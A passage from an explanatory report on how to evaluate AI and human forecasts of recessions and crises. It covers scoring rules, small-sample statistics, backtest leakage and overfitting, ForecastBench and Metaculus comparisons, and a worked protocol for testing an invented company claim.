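Probabilities give more information than yes-or-no forecasts, but for rare events the Brier score gives good and useless forecasters similar scores. The table shows Brier scores for the same 1,306 country-years. The fourth forecaster is hypothetical. It puts a fifth of the country-years into a high-risk group that contains half of the recessions, and forecasts the true recession rate for each group, 30% for the high-risk group and 7% for the rest.

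| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Private forecasters in April, scored as 0% or 100% | 0.119 |
| Always says 0% | 0.117 |
| Always says 11.7%, the base rate | 0.103 |
| Sorts country-years into high and low risk | 0.095 |

Knowing where half of next year's recessions will be is valuable, but it improves the score by only 0.008 over the base rate.

The gain from foreseeing crises can disappear if a test mixes them with ordinary questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who foresees every rare event but can only guess at the coin tosses scores 0.125. One who has no insight into the rare events but cuts the score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a better overall score, about 0.10. So a good Brier score on a large set of general questions is no evidence that a system can foresee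 crises.

*The problem with the Brier score* is more critical, concluding that nobody should rely on the score to choose between forecasts. If an event happens 10% of the time, a forecaster who always says 0% gets an average score of 0.100, and one who always says 25% gets 0.1125 (lower is better). The paper's conclusion seems too strong, because 0% is closer to 10% than 25% is. But a bank that treats a crisis as impossible may lose far more than one that overestimates the risk, and the Brier score doesn't account for that.

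### Skill and calibration

The skill score, which compares a Brier score with that of a reference forecast, makes small differences easier to see. The system that sorts country-years by risk has a skill of 0.08 against the base rate. But the score depends heavily on the reference, so a company's reported skill means very little unless the company names the reference it used. For example, a forecaster who always says 0% has a skill of 0.53 against one who always says 50%. Lahiri and Wang found that the SPF panel had much higher skill against a forecaster who assumes the latest quarter's outcome will repeat than against the base rate.

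A formula by the meteorologist Allan Murphy separates two things that the Brier score lumps together:

$$\text{Brier score} = b(1-b) + \text{miscalibration} - \text{resolution}$$

Here b is the base rate, and b(1 − b) is the score of someone who always forecasts it. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the event then happened. Resolution measures how far those frequencies differ from the base rate, and so how well the forecaster tells dangerous quarters from safe ones. In forecasts for the current quarter, resolution cut the SPF panel's score by 47% of b(1 − b) and miscalibration added back 12%. In forecasts four quarters ahead, resolution cut it by 8% and miscalibration added 13%, so the panel did worse than if it had always forecast the base rate.

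The panel's forecasts for that distance nevertheless looked best on Lahiri and Wang's calibration test. Paleka and colleagues use a papal election with 100 cardinals to show how calibration can mislead. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another who gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to everyone else is less well calibrated but has plainly made the better forecast. The second forecast also has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better).

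### Hit rates against false alarms

A tester can avoid choosing a warning threshold by trying all of them. Each threshold gives a hit rate (the share of recessions caught) and a false alarm rate (the share of quiet periods with a warning). Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen recession period received a higher probability than a randomly chosen quiet one. It is 0.5 for a forecaster without skill and 1 for a perfect one.

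The area depends only on the order of the probabilities. A system that gave 2% before every recession and 1% at all other times would have an area of 1, even though a 2% warning is too low to prompt action.

It also flatters forecasts of rare events. Lahiri and Yang (2023), in *ROC and PRC Approaches to Evaluate Recession Forecasts*, tested the gap between ten-year and three-month US interest rates as a predictor of a recession starting within twelve months, using daily data from 1962 to 2021. The area was between 0.87 and 0.91 in every period they tried, which most researchers would call very good. With a warning whenever the gap fell to 0.91 percentage points or less, the hit rate was 92% and the false alarm rate 25%. Yet 64% of the warnings were false. The two figures fit together because quiet days greatly outnumber the others. With hit rate H, false alarm rate F and base rate b:

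$$\text{share of warnings that are false} = \frac{F(1-b)}{F(1-b) + Hb}$$

In Lahiri and Yang's data, the base rate b was about 13%. If it were 3% and the hit rate and false alarm rate stayed the same, 90% of the warnings would be false, but the area under the ROC curve would not change.

Lahiri and Yang think this explains why professional forecasters seemed to ignore the yield curve, a puzzle raised by Rudebusch and Williams. Stekler and Ye reach a similar view in *Evaluating a Leading Indicator*, where they found that the yield spread predicted every recession but also gave many false signals. This weakens the earlier suggestion that the panel had overlooked good information. The economists may have known about the yield curve and had reason to be wary of it.

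A tester can instead plot the share of warnings that are right (precision) against the hit rate (recall). Billakanti and Shin's main score was the area under this precision-recall curve. For the yield spread, that area is between 0.50 and 0.60, while a forecaster with no skill would get at most 0.16. This score is less flattering, but it changes with the base rate, so a tester cannot compare a score for US recessions with one for banking crises. It also does not count correct calls of quiet periods.

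Neither curve shows how hard it is to choose a threshold in advance. The best threshold by one of Lahiri and Yang's measures reached 0.91 points only once their data extended to 2000. An economist in 1989 would have chosen a different one, so the 92% hit rate partly reflects hindsight.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score punishes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. For a stated probability p and an outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), it is:

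$$\text{log score} = -\left[\,o \ln p + (1-o)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

Some researchers leave out the minus sign, so that higher is better. With it, lower is better.

| Probability given before a crisis that came | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives a 0% chance to a crisis that then happens has an infinitely bad average, however good their other forecasts were. That suits a user who must never treat a crisis as impossible, but it lets one case decide a whole comparison, even when it is doubtful whether that case was a crisis. A system that had given Azerbaijan a 0.1% chance of a banking crisis in 2014 would score 0.001 on that question under Laeven and Valencia's 2020 list, which doesn't include the crisis, and 6.9 under their 2026 list, which does (lower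 is better).

Paleka and colleagues show that errors in the recorded outcomes also reward cautious forecasts. In their simplified model, in which true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100% and 5% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, a forecaster gets the best log score by keeping every forecast between about 9% and 91%. They recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration, since each has faults.

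### Counting the cost of errors

A finance ministry mainly wants to know whether acting on the forecasts would save money. Let a miss cost M and a false alarm cost A. If the probability of a crisis is p, acting on a warning has an expected cost of (1 − p)A and doing nothing has an expected cost of pM. The ministry should therefore act when:

$$p > \frac{A}{A+M}$$

The 25% threshold that Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues used makes sense if a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm. Lahiri and Wang reverse this in a footnote, treating a false alarm as nearly four times as bad as a miss, which looks like a mistake.

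The next table adds up the costs over the 1,306 country-years, counting a false alarm as 1.

| Cost of a miss | Never warn | Always warn | Private forecasters, April of the year before | AI system with 60 hits and 60 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 153 | 1,153 | 156 | 153 |
| 5 | 765 | 1,153 | 748 | 525 |
| 10 | 1,530 | 1,153 | 1,488 | 990 |

The private forecasters' predictions were worth following only if a miss did between 1.6 and 7.7 times as much harm as a false alarm. Below that range it was better never to warn, and above it, to warn every year. Even at a ratio of 5, following the predictions reduced total harm by only about 2% compared with never warning. The hypothetical AI system, which is as accurate as never warning, would reduce it by 31%.

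Every yes-or-no score implies a ratio between how bad a miss is and how bad a false alarm is, even if it is unstated. Accuracy weights the two errors equally. Peirce's score weights a miss (1 − b)/b times as heavily as a false alarm, where b is the base rate. That ratio is 7.5 for these data and 6.5 for Lahiri and Yang's. Peirce recognized this, and according to Murphy, his 1884 paper also included a formula for the average profit per forecast, quite possibly the first of its kind.

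Nobody knows the true costs of missed crises and false alarms, and they vary from case to case. Missing the 2008 recession, for example, was far more expensive than missing the 2001 one. A developer who chooses the cost ratio after seeing the results can pick the one that makes the system look best. Reporting the total cost over a range of ratios prevents this.

### What eight recessions can show

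All these scores come from a sample, which is very small for US recessions. The NBER lists eight since the SPF began in late 1968. Its *Business Cycle Dating* page gives February 2020 as the latest peak. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) reports that output grew at an annual rate of 4.2% in the third quarter of 2026, so a ninth recession probably has not begun yet.

Suppose an AI system catches all three recessions since 2000. If its true hit rate is h, the chance of catching all three is h³, which is 2.5% when h is 0.29. The usual 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate therefore runs from 29% to 100%. A system that misses seven recessions in ten could produce the same record by luck. Intervals calculated the same way for eight recessions are also wide.

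| Result | 95% interval for the true hit rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| 2 of 8 | 3% to 65% |
| 4 of 8 | 16% to 84% |
| 6 of 8 | 35% to 97% |
| 8 of 8 | 63% to 100% |

A system needs few hits to beat a very poor record. In April of the year before a recession, private forecasters caught 3.3% of recessions. A system with that hit rate would catch two or more of eight recessions only 2.6% of the time, so two hits in eight would be a statistically significant improvement. By October of that year, the forecasters' hit rate was 9.2%, and the same two hits would not be significantly better (p = 0.16).

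The calculation also ignores false alarms. A system that warned at random in a quarter of all periods would have a 63% chance of catching at least two of the eight recessions. A hit rate is therefore informative only alongside a false alarm rate. A fair comparison sets the AI system's warning threshold so that it gives as many false alarms as the experts did.

Since the AI system and the experts face the same recessions, the tester can also look only at those that one caught and the other missed. If the two were equally good, either would be equally likely to have caught each of these. The p-value is 0.06 if the AI system caught all of five such recessions, and 0.03 if it caught all of six. With eight recessions in the record, the AI system would therefore have to catch at least six that the experts missed, and miss none that they caught, to be significantly better at the 5% level. If the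 experts caught three, they missed only five, so the AI system could not reach that level.

### How many crises a test needs

The number of crises needed for a convincing test follows from a standard formula. Let h₀ be the experts' hit rate and h₁ the AI system's true hit rate at the same false alarm rate. For an 80% chance of finding the difference at the 5% significance level, the test needs about this many crises:

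$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{h_0(1-h_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{h_1(1-h_1)}}{h_1 - h_0}\right)^2$$

The last column assumes that US recessions keep coming at the rate of the past 58 years, one every seven years or so.

| Experts' hit rate | AI system's hit rate | Recessions needed | Years of US data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 86 | about 620 |
| 20% | 40% | 36 | about 260 |
| 50% | 60% | 194 | about 1,400 |
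| 50% | 70% | 47 | about 340 |

These figures are somewhat low because they treat the experts' hit rate as known exactly. Using probabilities doesn't help much, since the system that sorts country-years into high and low risk would still need about 710 independent country-years, containing some 83 recessions, to show that its lead over the base rate wasn't due to chance.

Forecasting more often does not increase the number of crises available for testing. Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues counted 43 months as followed by a recession within six months, but those months all belong to three recessions. A system that recognised the approach of the 2008 crisis would probably have done so in several consecutive months, and those forecasts together count as one success.

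### Why 153 recessions are fewer than they look

A panel of many countries is the obvious way to get more crises. An and colleagues' 153 recessions would probably be enough for most of the comparisons above if they were independent, but they fell in only 18 different years, and 40 were in 2009. A forecaster would have caught or missed most of those 40 together, depending on whether they foresaw the global crisis.

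Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size. If ρ is the correlation between the results for two recessions in the same year, and m is the number of recessions in the year of the average recession (17 in these data), then:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation within a year | Effective number of recessions, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 153 |
| 0.1 | 59 |
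| 0.2 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 17 |
| 1 | 9 |

The true correlation is uncertain but very unlikely to be zero, because all five of the private forecasters' correct April predictions were for 2008 or later. Even a correlation of 0.1 would leave too few recessions to distinguish a 20% hit rate from a 10% hit rate.

To avoid an overly narrow confidence interval, the tester should resample whole years instead of single country-years, so that the 40 recessions of 2009 enter or leave together. The comparison is also worth repeating without 2009. If the AI system's lead then disappears, the test has shown only that the system did well on one event. Banking crises, which also cluster around 2007–08, need the same checks.

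### Trying many versions

The p-values above assume that the developer tested one system once. Developers usually try many prompts, models and settings and report the best. Suppose none of the versions has any skill, and each warns at random in a quarter of all periods. One such version has a 2.7% chance of catching five or more of the eight US recessions. If the developer tries 20 independent versions, the chance that at least one does is about 43%, and with 100 versions it is 94%.

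A developer can easily reach 100 versions, since five prompts, four models, three search settings and two crisis lists make 120 combinations. Versions built on the same model tend to make the same forecasts, so the chance that one wins by luck is somewhat lower than if all the versions were independent. Nobody can calculate that chance unless the developer reports how many versions there were.

The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of versions. The best possible result on the eight US recessions, beating the experts on all of them, has a p-value of 0.0078. With seven or more versions even that result fails, because the corrected limit is 0.0071 or lower. The correction is too strict for versions that resemble each other, but it shows roughly how little evidence eight recessions provide.

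In finance, David Bailey, Marcos López de Prado and colleagues studied this problem as backtest overfitting. They split the past into blocks, pick the version that does best on half of them, and see how it ranks on the rest. They repeat this for every possible split to see how often the winner falls below the middle of the ranking. A tester could try this on eight US recessions. There are 70 ways to choose four for picking the winner and keep the other four for testing it, although each half would be very small.

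Rewriting prompts also brings the developer's hindsight into the backtest. If a system fails to predict the 2008 crisis and the developer adds an instruction to watch banks' short-term borrowing, the next run will probably do better, regardless of what was in the model's training data.

### Betting on one scenario

Another weakness of ranking many forecasters is that the honest one often doesn't win. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin toss. If it lands heads, each later coin in the test has a two-thirds chance of heads, and if it lands tails, a one-third chance. Nobody sees the result of the hidden toss, so the honest forecast for each later toss is 50%.

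| Forecaster | Average log score if the hidden coin is heads | If it is tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 67% heads | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Always says 33% heads | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Always says 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Lower scores are better, so the honest forecaster has the best average over both cases (0.69 against about 0.75). But in a long test, one of the other two will almost certainly come first.

A global crisis affects the answers for dozens of countries at once. In An and colleagues' data, 40 of 63 countries had a recession in 2009 and none did in 2007. A system that gave every country a 60% chance of recession would have a Brier score of 0.23 for 2009, against 0.50 for one that gave every country 12%. For 2007, the 60% forecast would score 0.36 and the 12% forecast 0.01. A benchmark that covered 2009 but not 2007 would therefore strongly favor the 60% forecast, even though it doesn't distinguish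 one country from another.

The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest said he had structured his answers to "maximize my probability of winning" instead of making each one as accurate as possible. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether language models do the same, since the models' forecasts are not very consistent with each other. Even without that intent, some of fifty systems will be more pessimistic than others by chance, and a test built around a crisis will rank the pessimistic ones highest.

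Paleka and colleagues advise testing on several separate periods. Both the forecast date and the period in which the questions settle have to change, so that the same uncertain event does not affect every test. Adding 2007 would be enough to erase the lead of the pessimist above. For US recessions, though, the record since 1968 contains at most eight such periods with a recession in them.

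## How language models have compared with forecasters, in hindsight and live

Most published claims that language models forecast the economy as well as professionals rest on backtests. When researchers have repeated the comparison on dates after the model's training cutoff, the model has usually done worse relative to the professionals. Newer systems that search the web have matched good human forecasters in live tests, but mostly on questions that settle within weeks or months.

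### The simulated Survey of Professional Forecasters

Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, simulated the SPF panel. The Philadelphia Fed keeps individual answers anonymous but names most panellists on its website, so the researchers could look up their education, employers and job titles. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini play each panellist in turn. For every quarter from 1999 to 2023, the model received the economic data available at the time and the panel's median forecasts from the previous survey, and was told to use nothing later. It then forecast the survey's variables for the current quarter and the next four.

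The table shows the average error, ignoring sign, of the median forecast from each panel.

| 1999–2023 | Simulated panel | Human panel |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, current quarter | 0.31 points | 0.38 points |
| Unemployment rate, four quarters ahead | 0.91 points | 0.94 points |
| Three-month interest rate, four quarters ahead | 1.15 points | 1.21 points |
| Output, current quarter | $91 billion | $126 billion |
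| Output, four quarters ahead | $524 billion | $568 billion |
| Consumer spending, four quarters ahead | $1,711 billion | $331 billion |

For unemployment and output, the simulated panel was closer to the outcomes than the human panel in 63% to 81% of quarters, depending on the horizon. Some of its other wins mean little. For example, it beat the human panel on the price level in at least 98% of quarters, but both panels missed by about 22 points on an index that averaged 92. Professional forecasters don't misjudge current prices by that much, so the forecasts and the outcomes probably use different base years.

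Hansen and colleagues tried to rule out leakage by asking the model to recall each figure instead of forecasting it. Its recall errors were on average about 17 times as large as its errors in forecasting the current quarter, and 38 times as large for output. They conclude that the model was not relying on memory. But for the series that matter most for recessions, the model recalled figures about as accurately as it forecast them, or more accurately. The recall error was 1.03 times the forecasting error for unemployment, 0.91 times for the three-month interest rate and 0.72 times for the ten-year rate.

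Removing the panellists' profiles, the economic data and the past survey medians raised the error for current output to 7.6 times its previous size. The simulated panel's skill on output therefore came largely from the human panel it was compared with. For unemployment, the error rose by only 12% for the current quarter and 10% for a year ahead. The model's training data evidently covered the history of unemployment, possibly including what happened after each forecast date.

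The simulated panel's interest rate forecasts after the 2008 crisis suggest hindsight, but only weakly. While the Federal Reserve held rates near zero, the human panel kept predicting that they would rise within a year. The simulated panel had those predictions in its prompt, yet its own year-ahead forecasts stayed near zero until the Fed began to raise rates in 2015. Repeating the current rate would have worked just as well for most of that time. In the third quarter of 2008, however, the two panels' forecasts of output and unemployment for the next quarter were almost identical, so the model does not seem to have used any knowledge of the crash there.

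Only the 2024 figures come from after the model's cutoff of October 2023. In the 1999–2023 backtest, the simulated panel's forecasts for the next quarter beat the human median on 16 of the 22 variables in the results. In 2024, they beat it on 7, and the panel's forecasts for two quarters ahead beat it on 4 and tied on one. Four quarters are too few for any of the 2024 differences to be statistically significant.

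The 2024 check also has faults. For the current quarter, the simulated panel's average error was 0.00 on all seven components of output and $0.12 billion on output itself, which the human panel missed by $118 billion. No forecaster is that accurate, so either the published figures were in the prompt or the table contains a mistake. If the figures were in the prompt, the simulated panel had an advantage and still did worse than the human panel at the longer horizons.

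Hansen and colleagues also report that the AI did better in 2024 when they compared only the best forecaster on each side. But in 63 of 66 entries, the "best human" error equals the median human error in the previous table. They seem to have compared the best simulated forecaster, chosen after the outcome was known, with a typical human forecaster.

Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) ran a similar exercise on 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey. At four rounds a year, that covers more than twelve years, so most of the rounds must predate the training cutoff of any model available in 2025. The same doubt applies to accuracy on those rounds.

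### Language models that read the Beige Book

The Federal Reserve's Beige Book, published eight times a year, collects what business contacts in its twelve districts say about the economy. In *Do Anecdotes Matter?*, Du, Haberkorn and colleagues (2026) measured its tone with FinBERT, a small language model tuned to judge whether financial text is positive or negative, and used the scores in regressions to explain output growth and recessions from 1980 to 2019. Central Banking's *Beige Books show promise at predicting recessions* reported that the scores predicted recessions better than the yield spread, a news index or the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF).

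Leakage through the language model is a smaller worry here than in the simulated survey. FinBERT only scores tone, so its output can't reveal that a recession began in December 2007. Its scores could still carry some hindsight, since it learned from text written later, but the texts it scores were written at the time. In *Predictive Power of LLMs in Financial Markets*, Shi and Hollifield (2024) instead used a chat model, GPT-3.5, to predict from the Beige Book how the prices of different assets would move together. They concluded that GPT-3.5 had "too much look-ahead bias" and that older models still did better.

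The larger problem with the claim about recessions is that, for the main results, Du and colleagues judged each equation by how well it fitted the same 159 quarters they had used to estimate it, which is not a backtest. An equation with the Beige Book's tone explained 23.3% of the variation in current growth, compared with 23.7% for the news index, 18.1% for the SPF's growth forecast and 15.4% for the yield spread. For recessions, they compared the tone scores with the SPF panel's growth forecast, although the panel also gives a probability that output will fall.

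They did test the growth equations on the quarters from 2020 on. Adding the Beige Book to the fullest equation cut the typical error in estimating current-quarter growth by 5% to 11%, depending on the starting quarter, but the reduction was not statistically significant. They found minimal evidence that it helped forecast growth in later quarters.

Other Federal Reserve research covers recessions more directly. *Forecasting US Recessions in Real-Time Using Regional Economic Sentiment* (2025), from the Cleveland Fed, describes a model that forecast reliably from the mid-1980s through the 2020 recession but has given several false alarms since. Cleveland Fed economists attribute the false alarms to a split after 2021 between what business leaders say and what the economy does. The bank's *Model based on Beige Book text predicts a 24% chance of recession* (2025) gives the model's reading for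 October 2025 and warns that the model has become less reliable. Boston Fed economists found in *The Beige Book's Value for Forecasting Recessions* (2025) that adding the Beige Book's tone to an established model of recession risk over twelve months did not clearly improve it.

### ChatGPT on inflation, before and after its cutoff

Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici (2024) had Google's PaLM model forecast US inflation as of past dates, and Hansen and colleagues report that its forecasts often beat the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF). In *ChatMacro*, a San Francisco Fed paper, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether such results hold up in live forecasting. From 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo every hour to forecast US inflation for the current month and each of the next twelve. In October 2025 they asked it the same question for dates from January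 2019 to April 2024, with the usual instruction to use no information from after each date.

For the current month, they compared the language model's forecasts with those of a statistical model that the Cleveland Fed updates daily. They took April 2023 as the language model's cutoff, though OpenAI has also given December 2023.

| | Hindsight, before the cutoff (January 2019 to April 2023) | Hindsight, after the cutoff (May 2023 to April 2024) | Live (May 2024 to June 2025) |
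|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, ChatGPT | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.080 |
| Mean squared error, Cleveland Fed | 0.098 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| ChatGPT's error as a multiple of the Cleveland Fed's | 2.2 | 12.8 | 7.3 |
| Months with the wrong direction, ChatGPT | 24% | 67% | 54% |
| Months with the wrong direction, Cleveland Fed | 18% | 8% | 15% |

ChatGPT's error was smallest in the live period, but only because inflation had calmed down, which made forecasting easier for everyone. Its forecasts were far worse relative to the Cleveland Fed's than they had been earlier, and about half the time it was wrong about whether inflation would rise or fall. Its relative accuracy fell at its training cutoff, a year before the live test began. The instruction to ignore later information was the same before and after the cutoff.

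Over the live period, the model gave nearly the same path for the next twelve months each time Alam and colleagues asked. Its forecasts in hindsight had varied much more. When the researchers set the date to May 2021 and asked for inflation a year later, 17.5% of the answers were 8.6%, although inflation had not gone above 5% in the previous ten years. The actual figure for May 2022 was 8.53%.

Missing news probably contributed to the gap, along with leaked outcomes. This version of the model had no internet access, so by June 2025 its latest news was at least eighteen months old, while the Cleveland Fed's model took in new data every day. A human forecaster who had gone that long without news would also have been out of date. When Alam and colleagues added the top ten search results to the prompt, the forecasts moved more but did not get reliably closer to the truth. The study shows that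 a backtest badly overstated how well this model would forecast live, but it does not show how much of the difference came from remembered answers and how much from missing news.

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* supplies the news. For six months, four models with web search estimated 16 US indicators every hour until the official release. The score starts from the fact that share prices react when a figure differs from the consensus of economists on Bloomberg. The researchers convert each model's estimate into a predicted move in share prices around the release and compare it with the actual one:

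$$\text{score} = \frac{S_{\text{consensus}} - S_{\text{model}}}{S_{\text{consensus}} + S_{\text{model}}}$$

Each S is a sum of squared errors in predicting those moves. A score of 0 means the model did as well as the consensus, and a positive score means it did better. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, tied with the consensus. A model that just repeated the consensus would also score 0, but the researchers ran three tests for copying and found no sign of it.

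This result is much better than ChatGPT's, and no outcomes leaked into it. But the task was much easier than predicting a crisis, because the models estimated a month or quarter that had ended or was about to end.

### Level with superforecasters

The best-known claim of parity between AI and human forecasters comes from ForecastBench, a live test that isn't specific to economics. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it and regularly sets 500 new questions, half about data series such as share prices and economic statistics and half from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The institute compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported results on ForecastBench that were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'.

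The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* followed in July 2026. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, gathers recent news, gets forecasts from several language models, and uses another model to combine their reasoning. Its p-value against the superforecasters was 0.41, and those of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. The data therefore don't show a difference between these systems and the superforecasters, but one may still exist, and a small or noisy human sample makes it harder to detect.

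The human sample is small and old. According to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a forum post with published code, 39 superforecasters gave their forecasts on a single day, 21 July 2024, and only 57 of their platform questions had settled by August 2026. The AI systems answered later questions. To compare them, the institute adjusts for how hard each question was. On platform questions it subtracts the squared error of the market price from the squared error of the forecast:

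$$\text{adjusted score} = (p - o)^2 - (m - o)^2$$

Here p is the forecast, m is the price on the day forecasts were due, and o is the outcome (1 or 0). A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. The superforecasters averaged −0.0173 and Cassi's system −0.0220, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this comparison on several grounds. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but most of its points are fair. AI systems keep improving, while the human scores are still those from 2024. The superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although experiments have shown that teams do better. Some of the platform questions could be answered from a database, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

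The institute had warned that its comparison becomes less reliable over time and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

### Copying the market price

Good Judgment's most serious objection is that a system can look like a good forecaster by repeating the market's probability, without working anything out itself. On platform questions, forecasters can see the market's price as of ten days before the forecasts are due. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

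Dominus measured how much knowing the market price improves forecasts. The table uses ForecastBench's index for platform questions, which converts the adjusted scores to a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Forecaster | Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | about 50 |
| The institute's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeats the price it saw | 70.9 |
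| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Ordinary models that were not given the market price did barely better than always forecasting 50%. Giving them the price improved their forecasts greatly, but they would have done better still by copying it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because ForecastBench scores forecasts against a market price ten days more recent than the one the forecasters saw.

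Dominus also gives the best replies to the objection. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some cited them in their reasoning. Others had singled out Cassi's system and the superforecasters in advance, and if we test only those two, both beat the market (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). So the leading system seems to add some information beyond the price, about as much as the superforecasters did. But *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) reports that general-purpose models contributed almost nothing beyond the price across 25 rounds, and that newer models contributed no more than older ones.

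Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system matched the market but relied heavily on market trackers, and Good Judgment says its superforecasters beat both. It also says that when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, futures markets swung towards an end to rate rises, while its superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right. Good Judgment chose these examples of its own success. Ignoring alarming news avoids false alarms, but it would have been a serious mistake in September 2008.

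### People and machines on the same live questions

The Metaculus contests avoid the frozen baseline because professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions at the same time. The score below compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of professionals. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
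| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the latest gap between professional forecasters and bots is far from significant (p = 0.935). Good Judgment had cited the professionals' large lead in these contests as evidence against parity, and that lead has gone. People still took the top four places among individual forecasters in the summer. The result also depends on which bots are included, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

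These contests are the strongest evidence that AI systems now forecast ordinary questions about as well as skilled people. The forecaster de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best humans, but a year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thinks they are close. He works with an AI forecasting company, though the leaderboards support his view.

### From ordinary questions to crises

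A system that forecasts most things as well as experts may not match them on crises. The Metaculus questions settle quickly. The spring 2026 contest opened in January, and its questions had answers by May. The SPF panel also has some skill that close to the event, but none a year ahead.

Market prices are another reason for caution. About half of ForecastBench's platform questions have a market price within five points of 0% or 100%, so traders already considered the outcome nearly certain. A finance ministry that asks about a banking crisis in Azerbaijan will probably find no market to consult. The baseline models scored only 51.5 without a price. Cassi's system might also do poorly without one, but nobody has published the same comparison for it. Prices may also be less reliable where the stakes are high. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*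 (2026) reports that forecasts on four platforms matched how often events happened overall but were biased in some highly consequential areas.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats top humans on ordinary questions and asks how far that skill extends to other kinds. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. Central banks often ask such questions about crises, such as whether banks would fail if interest rates rose. Alexander also notes that AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2026, although that summer the best human and AI forecasters had given this only a 5% chance of happening that year. A single surprise proves little about a 5% forecast, but both groups have underestimated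 AI progress year after year. They may both be poor at predicting breaks with the past, in which case matching the experts would be weak evidence that AI can predict crises.

There is almost no live evidence on crises themselves. The last US recession, in 2020, came before the release of any of the chat models above. FinBERT came out in 2019, but Du and colleagues left 2020 out of their main regressions. The closest the US has come to a banking crisis since then, the run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, is not on Laeven and Valencia's list. The years since 2022 can therefore only be used to test whether a chat model raises false alarms.

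Other countries provide more events to test on. In An and colleagues' data, about five of the 63 countries had a recession in an average year, excluding 2009. By Laeven and Valencia's rule, there were nearly five currency crises a year up to 2017. At that rate, about twenty would have begun since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Forecasts from the models of the day, recorded before those events, would be live evidence. ForecastBench and Metaculus score systems on all kinds of questions together, so their published results don't show how the systems did on such events.

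## What a credible backtest must show: a worked protocol

Suppose a company announces that its language model "would have called seven of the eight US recessions since 1968 a year ahead", missing only the one that began in July 1981. The company, its claim and its test results are invented. For each recession, the company picked a date about a year before it began, gave the model economic data and web search results, told it to ignore anything after that date, and read its answer.

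### Step 1: Publish the events and the rule

Eight dates that all precede a recession cannot reveal false alarms. A tester would instead take one date in the middle of every quarter, from November 1968, when the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) began, to November 2024. Ending there leaves twelve months for a recession to start after the last date, and about another year for the NBER to announce it. Of these 225 dates, 31 fall during a recession, 32 in the twelve months before one, and 162 at other times.

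The tester also writes down what counts as a call. Here, a warning is a probability of at least 30% that a recession will begin within twelve months. The system has called a recession if it gave a warning on the earliest of the four dates before it, ten to twelve months ahead.

Under this rule, the 1990 recession no longer counts as a hit, which leaves six. The company had counted the model's August 1989 output, "risks are building", as a call, but when the tester asks for a probability, the model gives 20%. The model also warns on 54 of the 162 quiet dates, which the company's test on eight dates could not have shown.

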